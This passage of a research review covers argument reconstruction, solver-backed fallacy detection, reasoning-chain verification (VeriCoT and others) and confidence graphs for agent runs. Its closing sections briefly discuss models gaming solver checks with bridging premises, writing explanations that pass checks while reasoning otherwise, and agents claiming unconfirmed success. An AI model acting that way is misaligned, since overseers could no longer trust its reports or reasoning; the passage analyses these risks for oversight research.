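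If the solver finds no counterexample, anyone who accepts every premise in the formula, including the added ones, has to accept the conclusion. A counterexample is enough to show that an argument is bad only when the argument is a formal fallacy, where the speaker claims a guarantee that the form doesn't provide. For any other argument, someone still has to decide whether the premises are true and relevant, and how likely they make the conclusion. GAAR therefore treats formal fallacies separately. Only 6 percent of the items in LOGIC are classed as "deductive fallacy".

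The benchmark does not test for half of this problem because it contains no arguments like the one about Calgary. All its good arguments are SNLI entailments, so rejecting sound generalizations from experience, which are common in newspaper columns, does not lower NL2FOL's score.

### Does a solver make the verdict steadier?

A solver works only with symbols, so replacing every "dog" with "teapot" shouldn't change its answer. Bansal and colleagues tested this in September 2025 with LINC and its theorem prover, Prover9. They used 81 problems from FOLIO in which other researchers had swapped key nouns for implausible ones without changing the correct answer. Each model answered each problem ten times, and the majority answer counted. The table shows percent accuracy on the original problems, then on the altered ones.

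| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | LINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 85 → 44 | 88 → 62 | 60 → 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 → 48 | 93 → 73 | 60 → 56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 65 | 88 → 86 | 67 → 67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 → 73 | 93 → 90 | 69 → 67 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93 → 81 | 89 → 90 | 70 → 74 |

After the swap, LINC's accuracy changed by at most 5 points, while direct answers lost between 11 and 41. This is good evidence that a solver protects against misleading words. But step-by-step reasoning was still more accurate than LINC for all five models, and for three of them its accuracy hardly fell. It was also more accurate for all five on FOLIO's full validation set of 204 problems.

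LINC's answers are stable partly because it repeats the same mistakes. For example, it leaves related predicates unconnected, such as Dog in one premise and CuteDog in another, so the answer is "uncertain" even when the animals are renamed. Bansal and colleagues also had the models explain each translation in words before writing it. This raised LINC's accuracy on the full set by 1 to 10 points, but it stayed below the accuracy of reasoning without a solver. In a preliminary test, sending the prover's error messages back to the model produced more formulas that ran but fewer correct answers.

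NL2FOL's similar scores on LOGIC and LOGICCLIMATE are consistent with this result, but they involve a different kind of change. Swapping nouns leaves the argument intact, while moving from quiz questions to news brings longer sentences, missing context and different labels. The FOLIO problems also come already split, so the experiment doesn't test whether rewording would change a split. All five models are small, and if larger ones can reason in words without being confused by swapped nouns, as Qwen2.5 32B mostly did, the solver's advantage here may not last.

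### Writing out the form before naming the fallacy

Some later studies break the judgement into steps without using a solver. They have models identify the type of fallacy, which is harder than detecting whether there is one.

Papadopulos and colleagues came closest to testing whether extracting an argument's structure first helps. They had o4-mini derive a few typical patterns for each fallacy from LOGIC's training examples. In one condition, a model picked the pattern closest to the argument and then named the fallacy. In another, it first wrote out the argument's form with letters in place of the content, then matched that form to a pattern. The table gives percent accuracy on LOGIC's test set of about 300 items.

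| Model | List of names only | Match to a pattern | Write the form, then match |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.7 | 70.1 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.7 | 73.5 | 70.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7 | 71.5 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.8 | 66.2 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.5 | 67.2 | 66.8 |

Compared with pattern matching, writing out the form lowered accuracy for five of the six models. Several of these differences are small enough to be chance, though DeepSeek-R1's loss of 9 points probably isn't. Writing out the form looks helpful when compared with the bare list, but that comparison also includes the benefit of the patterns.

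In one of their examples, a teaching assistant suggests a few extra points for students who finished a hard assignment, and the professor replies that giving everyone a perfect score would stop students from working. In LOGIC, this is a fallacy of extension, an attack on an exaggerated version of someone's view. Llama's form kept the perfect scores but left out the original suggestion. Gemma's form kept the suggestion but left out the perfect scores, so the professor seemed to object to extra points. Neither form showed that the professor had exaggerated the suggestion, and both models named the wrong fallacy. The form by o4-mini kept the suggestion and the exaggerated version separate, and its answer was right. NL2FOL's format of claims and one implication would also have trouble with this example, because it has no place for what the other person said.

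*Follow My Lead* (Wang, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) split the definitions of fallacies rather than the arguments, turning each of 232 definitions into a series of yes-or-no questions. It tested models on one statement per fallacy. With plain definitions, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered correctly 42 to 44 percent of the time. The questions raised Claude's accuracy to 55.2 percent but lowered GPT-4o's to 36.6 and Gemini's to 39.2.

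Adding a graph of fallacies that models often confuse raised all three above their starting points, to 62.9, 47.8 and 52.2 percent. But Wang and colleagues built the graph from the models' own mistakes on the same 232 statements, so the gain is likely to be smaller on new ones. They wrote the graph in Prolog, a logic programming language, but did not use a program to test the arguments themselves.

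They also tried narrowing down the answer in three stages, starting with whether the fallacy was formal or informal. Accuracy fell to about 25 percent. Most errors occurred at the middle stage, and the models rarely went back to correct them even though the prompt allowed it. A pipeline that splits an argument first also risks leaving errors from that step uncorrected.

### Newer models and a different use of proof

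Huang and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model named a fallacy and explained its choice, and the system then translated the explanation, rather than the argument, into Lean, a proof checker. More than 90 percent of the labels came with an explanation that passed, for nearly all the models, but only about 20 percent of the labels matched the human ones.

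Passing the Lean check is easy under this design. In the published example, the model labels a vague sentence about strange things happening on Earth a faulty generalization. The Lean code assumes that the evidence is vague, that the claim lacks detail and draws a broad conclusion, and that anything with these features is a faulty generalization. The conclusion then follows immediately, much as it does when someone adds "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true" to an argument. Lean cannot check whether the sentence has those features.

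The low match rate is also less bad than it looks. GPT-5 gave 290 labels to the 107 sentences, but 72 percent of them have only one official label. The other sentences have at most three each, so at least two-fifths of GPT-5's labels had to count as wrong. Some of the official labels are doubtful too, as the sentence about Barrie shows.

NL2FOL's satisfiability check shows whether a conclusion follows from the premises in the formula, but these include premises that the system added. Huang and colleagues object that the check doesn't show that the conclusion follows from the stated premises, which is a fair criticism only because of those additions.

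None of these 2026 studies compares a direct prompt with a solver-backed pipeline on the same arguments. The NL2FOL experiment still seems to be the only such comparison for fallacies in ordinary prose, and its strongest models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, date from 2024. o1-preview has only a direct-prompt score because it couldn't complete the pipeline.

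## How is the method used to train models and to check their reasoning?

Ryu and colleagues used GAAR both to analyse arguments and to produce training data. Their dataset, Arguinas, pairs 3,175 arguments with GAAR's reconstructions, which average 8.15 premises, about 41 percent of them unstated. People wrote 43 percent of the arguments, and language models, mostly versions of GPT-5, wrote the rest. A model trained on Arguinas receives an argument and instructions on argument types, and learns to write the same premises and conclusion as GAAR.

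### Does practice at reconstruction help?

To find out, Ryu and colleagues fine-tuned small models, training them further on examples from Arguinas, and then tested them on seven other tasks. Three involve judging the quality of arguments. The other four are deciding whether a conclusion adds anything new to its premises, picking the correct unstated premise, deciding whether a legal argument is correct, and answering reading questions that require logical reasoning.

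The main experiment began with base models, which have learned from general text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model was trained first on Arguinas or an alternative, then on the task's own examples. The total number of training steps was the same in every case. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The last column is the average of all seven scores, calculated from the published scores.

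| First stage of training | Legal arguments | Unstated premises | New conclusions | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 91.7 | 53.1 | 66.4 |
| The arguments in Arguinas, without reconstructions | 57.9 | 88.6 | 46.4 | 65.0 |
| Free-form analyses of the arguments | 56.4 | 89.9 | 46.4 | 64.4 |
| EntailmentBank | 61.2 | 90.6 | 46.0 | 66.1 |
| AAAC | 61.6 | 90.7 | 49.9 | 66.9 |
| Arguinas | 62.9 | 92.6 | 53.4 | 68.8 |

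AAAC and EntailmentBank are older reconstruction datasets. A program generated AAAC's arguments from logical formulas, and EntailmentBank's come from question-answering data.

Training on Arguinas improved all seven scores, but nearly half of the total gain came from legal arguments, where the score rose by 8.2 points. Training on AAAC, whose arguments are artificial, raised the same score by 6.9 points. Practice at almost any kind of reconstruction therefore seems to help with legal arguments, and GAAR's more realistic examples add about a point. Outside legal arguments, the older datasets often made the model worse, while Arguinas gave small improvements.

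Training on the reconstructions could have given better results than training on free-form analyses because of a better teacher model rather than the list of premises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reconstructions, whereas Qwen3-235B wrote the analyses. Ryu and colleagues also trained a model on GAAR's reconstructions from before any faithfulness feedback, and the gains were smaller than with the final versions. Claude wrote both versions, so the quality of the reconstructions does seem to matter.

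They also trained instruction-following models on Arguinas alone. Qwen3-4B-Instruct then did better on five of the seven tasks, and Qwen2.5-7B on six. Qwen2.5-7B's score on one argument-quality task rose from 22.4 to 33.8, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on legal arguments fell from 65.4 to 61.8. That was still only about a point below the 8B model's score in the table. The best small model for legal arguments was Qwen3-4B-Instruct without the extra training.

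Training on reconstructions of fallacious arguments lowered the scores, so Ryu and colleagues left those out of the experiments above. They attribute the drop to the small number of fallacies in the seven tasks. That is plausible, but it also means that the tasks are a poor test of critical thinking as a whole, much of which consists of noticing bad reasoning. Training on arguments of 290 words or more also lowered the scores, as did training on those with nine or more premises, probably because most arguments in the tasks are short.

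Reinforcement learning could avoid the problem of training on only one reconstruction when several may be faithful. The model would write its own reconstruction and receive a reward based on its quality. Ryu and colleagues left this for future work because they had no reliable enough way to measure quality. Their caution seems right, since a model could pass a solver's check by adding a premise that connects the stated premises to the conclusion, which would make any argument valid. A judge that errs in about one comparison in ten would also make many mistakes that the model could exploit.

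### Testing the premises of peer reviews

In ReviewScore, Ryu and colleagues use reconstructions to check peer reviews written by people. They call a point in a review *misinformed* if it is a question that the paper under review already answers, or a criticism that is wrong or has a wrong premise. If the reviewer gives reasons for a criticism, a judge rates each premise in AAR's reconstruction from 1 to 5, based on the paper, the work it cites or general knowledge. A premise rated 3 or higher counts as true, and a single false premise makes the criticism misinformed.

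Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours rating reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference, to test whether models could do the judging. They rated 657 points, including 422 criticisms with reasons, which had 1,748 premises in total. They judged 26.4 percent of questions and 15.2 percent of criticisms to be misinformed.

The table compares models' ratings with these human ratings for criticisms with reasons. F1 measures how well a model identifies the misinformed criticisms, and kappa measures how closely it agrees with the human ratings on the five-point scale.

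| Model | F1, whole criticism | F1, by premise | Kappa, whole criticism | Kappa, by premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Part of the rise in F1 probably comes from the scoring rule. If one false premise is enough to label a criticism misinformed, more criticisms will get that label, and a high F1 is easier to reach when the label is common. Kappa, which roughly doubled or tripled for every model, is better evidence because it uses a weighted average of the premise ratings.

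The agreement is still too low for a conference to reject review points automatically. The human annotators did not agree very closely either, with a median agreement of 0.49 across groups on a similar scale. They also skipped the premises of any reconstruction they rated below 4 out of 5 for faithfulness, so the scores show how well models judge premises after a good reconstruction, not how well the whole process works.

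Giving Claude Sonnet 4 the authors' reply to the review raised its F1 from 0.40 to 0.49 for criticisms with reasons, but lowered it from 0.22 to 0.13 for criticisms without reasons. Ryu and colleagues suspect that the drop occurred because the authors' account biased the model. A reply may be more useful when there is a particular premise for it to answer.

Fact-checkers can split a statement in a similar way. *TRUST Agents* (Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would split "The policy reduced unemployment and increased wages in 2024" into its parts and write a formula for how they combine. Several prompted versions of a model check each part against retrieved evidence, and a program works out the overall verdict. On a benchmark of short political statements, the system scored lower than ordinary trained classifiers, partly because it often declined to give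 a verdict.

### Splitting a model's reasoning

Many models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Each step is the implication of a small argument, and the claims are whatever that step relies on. Splitting each step separately avoids a limit of NL2FOL's format, because an intermediate conclusion can be the implication of one split and a claim in the next.

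*LLMSR@XLLM25* (Li, Wan and Sui, 2025) describes an entry in a shared task, a competition in which every team works on the same data. The entry used few-shot prompts with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. In the first call, with two solved examples in the prompt, the model listed the conditions that the problem states. In the second, with three solved examples, it divided a chain of thought into statements, paired each one with its evidence, and judged whether the evidence entailed the statement.

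| What the model had to get right | F1, first test set | F1, second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of the problem | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| Statements | 33.0 | 47.3 |
| Statements and their evidence | 13.9 | 20.2 |
| Statements, evidence and verdicts | 7.8 | 11.6 |

The second test set is the fairer one, because the team chose the number of examples by comparing scores on the first. Li and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is judging the logic. The scores suggest that finding the evidence is at least as hard. Dividing each score by the one above it gives a rough idea: about 43 percent of the correctly identified statements had the right evidence, and about 58 percent of those pairs had the right verdict. (Guessing would get about half the verdicts right, so the model wasn't good at that either.)

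The entry still came fifth, and Llama 3 8B is far behind current models. But the result shows that a high score at the first stage can be misleading, because a model can list the conditions of a problem fairly well and still be unable to identify which of them a given step uses.

### Giving each step to a solver

VeriCoT, a system by Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, uses a solver for the verdict. It keeps a growing list of formulas that it has accepted so far, and handles each step of the chain as follows:

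1. A language model translates the step into a formula, reusing earlier predicates where it can.
2. If the formula contradicts the list, the system reports a contradiction.
3. If the formula follows from the list, the system accepts the step and adds it.
4. Otherwise, the model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The system keeps those that are consistent with the list and tests the step again.
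5. If the step still doesn't follow, the system reports it as ungrounded.

In the paper's example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023", or age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. A solver can't derive this from his birth year alone because it has no information about how ages work. The model therefore adds the premise that nobody's age is more than the current year minus their birth year. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows. A source document supplies the rule that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify, so Charlie qualifies.

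The premise puts Charlie's age at 18 or less, so it would not contradict the step "Charlie is at most 15", although Feng and colleagues say the system would have reported a contradiction for that step. To find one, the solver also needs a lower limit, for example that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one, which would make Charlie at least 17. Without a lower limit, the system treats the false step as unsupported and searches for a premise that would support it. A second model can review the added premises, which would matter in this case.

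Feng and colleagues tested the system on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The last column below follows from the paper's figures but does not appear in the paper.

| Problems | Chains that passed | Correct answers, chains that passed | Correct answers, chains that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (synthetic logic) | 45% | 94% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25% | 84% | 80% |
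| SARA (tax law) | 15% | 87% | 79% |

On synthetic logic problems, a reasoning chain that passes the check is a strong sign that the answer is right. Passing is very little evidence of a right answer on biomedical questions, because chains that failed led to the right answer almost as often. Most chains failed, usually because of an ungrounded step. Some of those steps were surely wrong even though the answer was right. The method is meant to catch such errors, but the figures don't show how many there were.

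When a chain failed, the system could send the errors back to the model for revision, which raised the share of chains that passed by 8 to 15 points. Accuracy hardly changed, falling by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA. The revisions mostly made the reasoning easier to verify, which has some value to a reader.

Researchers can also use the checks to select training data. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning chains written by Claude, using either a random selection or only chains that had passed. Accuracy on ProofWriter stayed at about 47 percent with random chains and reached 51.1 percent with verified ones. On BioASQ, the difference was only 1.2 points. They then trained the model on pairs of chains for the same problem, teaching it to prefer the one that passed. This raised the pass rate by about 4 points on both datasets but changed accuracy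 by no more than one point.

### Later step checkers

Several systems from 2026 address weaknesses in this kind of check. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, point out that a model that reads the reasoning while listing the facts of the problem may leave out a condition that the reasoning violates. For instance, if a robot's route crosses a forbidden square, the model may omit the rule against crossing it. Their system therefore uses one model call to list the facts and rules from the problem alone, and a later call to translate the reasoning. The same precaution might help when splitting ordinary arguments, though opinion columns rarely come with a separate statement of the facts.

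VeryTrace also divides the checking between a program and a language model. The program recalculates any arithmetic and confirms that each step relies only on earlier ones, which rules out the kind of circular reasoning that a solver accepts. The language model judges only the steps that the program can't check, such as those that depend on common sense.

To guard against contradictory premises, *Sequent-Prover* (2026) counts a statement as proved only if the solver finds that the premises can all be true together, but not if the statement is false. Its training examples must also include at least one nontrivial solver call, so that a model doesn't learn to run trivial checks.

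Other systems work in smaller units. *SymStep* (2026) runs a separate symbolic check on each statement, and *LogicTrack* (2026) goes back to the first step that fails, before the error can affect later ones. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), the model splits its own reasoning into steps. For each inference, it lists the premises or earlier steps used, one new formula and the rule that justifies it, so no second model has to infer what a step relied on. However, the premises in those problems are already formulas, which avoids the hardest part of working with prose.

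### Splitting an agent's claim of success

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by editing files and running programs. When it finishes, someone has to decide whether to trust the result. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) treat "the agent completed its task" as a conclusion and have a model work backwards to the premises that conclusion needs.

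One example is an agent that must fix an averaging function, which skips the last number. The model first splits success into two claims, "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". It then restates the first as a claim about the code, that the loop now handles every intended number exactly once. At each split, every part should be necessary for the original claim, and the parts together should be enough to establish it.

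Next, the model attaches evidence from the record of the agent's work. A correct result from running the repaired function supports the statement about the loop. If the agent gave up on the project's test suite because some software wouldn't install, the model records that as *unverified*. This label is useful because agents often fail by not confirming that something worked. The model then gives each of the final statements a probability in a separate call, and a program multiplies the probabilities.

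This approach doesn't use a solver, and one would add little, because the inference is valid by design if the parts together are enough for success. The conclusion then depends on whether the list of parts is complete and whether each part is true.

King and colleagues tested this on 2,094 agent runs and compared it with asking a model how likely the agent was to have succeeded. These are the results with Qwen-3.8 27B as the estimator. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate, so lower is better. The ranking score is the chance that a successful run gets a higher confidence than a failed one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

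| Benchmark | Calibration error, direct | Calibration error, graph | Ranking, direct | Ranking, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office systems) | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SkillsBench (long tasks) | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The graph gives much more realistic probabilities, but with this model it was no better overall at telling good runs from bad ones. Multiplication may explain part of the improvement in calibration. Models asked directly are badly overconfident, and multiplying probabilities lowers the result, even if the individual judgements add little. For example, six statements at 0.9 each give 0.53. King and colleagues report that the graph's advantage remains after they correct the confidence scores, so lower numbers probably don't explain all of it. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the estimator, the graph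 also improved the ranking scores on all three benchmarks, from 0.50–0.57 to 0.62–0.67.

They also tested how much of the benefit came from the split itself. On a separate set of 495 runs, a model that only reasoned about the parts in its prompt had a calibration error of 0.38. Building the graph and then asking for one overall probability gave 0.35, and scoring each statement separately gave 0.10. Writing out the premises therefore helped little unless each one was scored separately.

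### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Splitting arguments is attractive for overseeing models because small statements are easier to judge than long chains of reasoning. A reviewer who couldn't follow a tax calculation could still say whether a person's age can exceed the current year minus their birth year. The ReviewScore results suggest that models, at least, judge better this way. King and colleagues use case studies to show how a person could inspect a graph and overrule it, but they don't measure how many more failures people would catch.

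Splitting an argument captures only the reasoning a model writes down. The model may reach its answer in some other way and then write steps that pass the checks. If it is trained to prefer chains that pass, a higher pass rate could therefore mean sounder reasoning or just tidier explanations. The small changes in accuracy after VeriCoT's preference training don't show which happened. It would probably be safer to keep some checks out of training and use them only for monitoring.

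Confidence graphs are less exposed to this problem because much of their evidence comes from what the agent did. If the agent never ran the tests, the record contains no test results, whatever the agent claims in its final message. But the graph can only include evidence that the record contains and the model identifies, and the record may not include the agent's reasons for an action.
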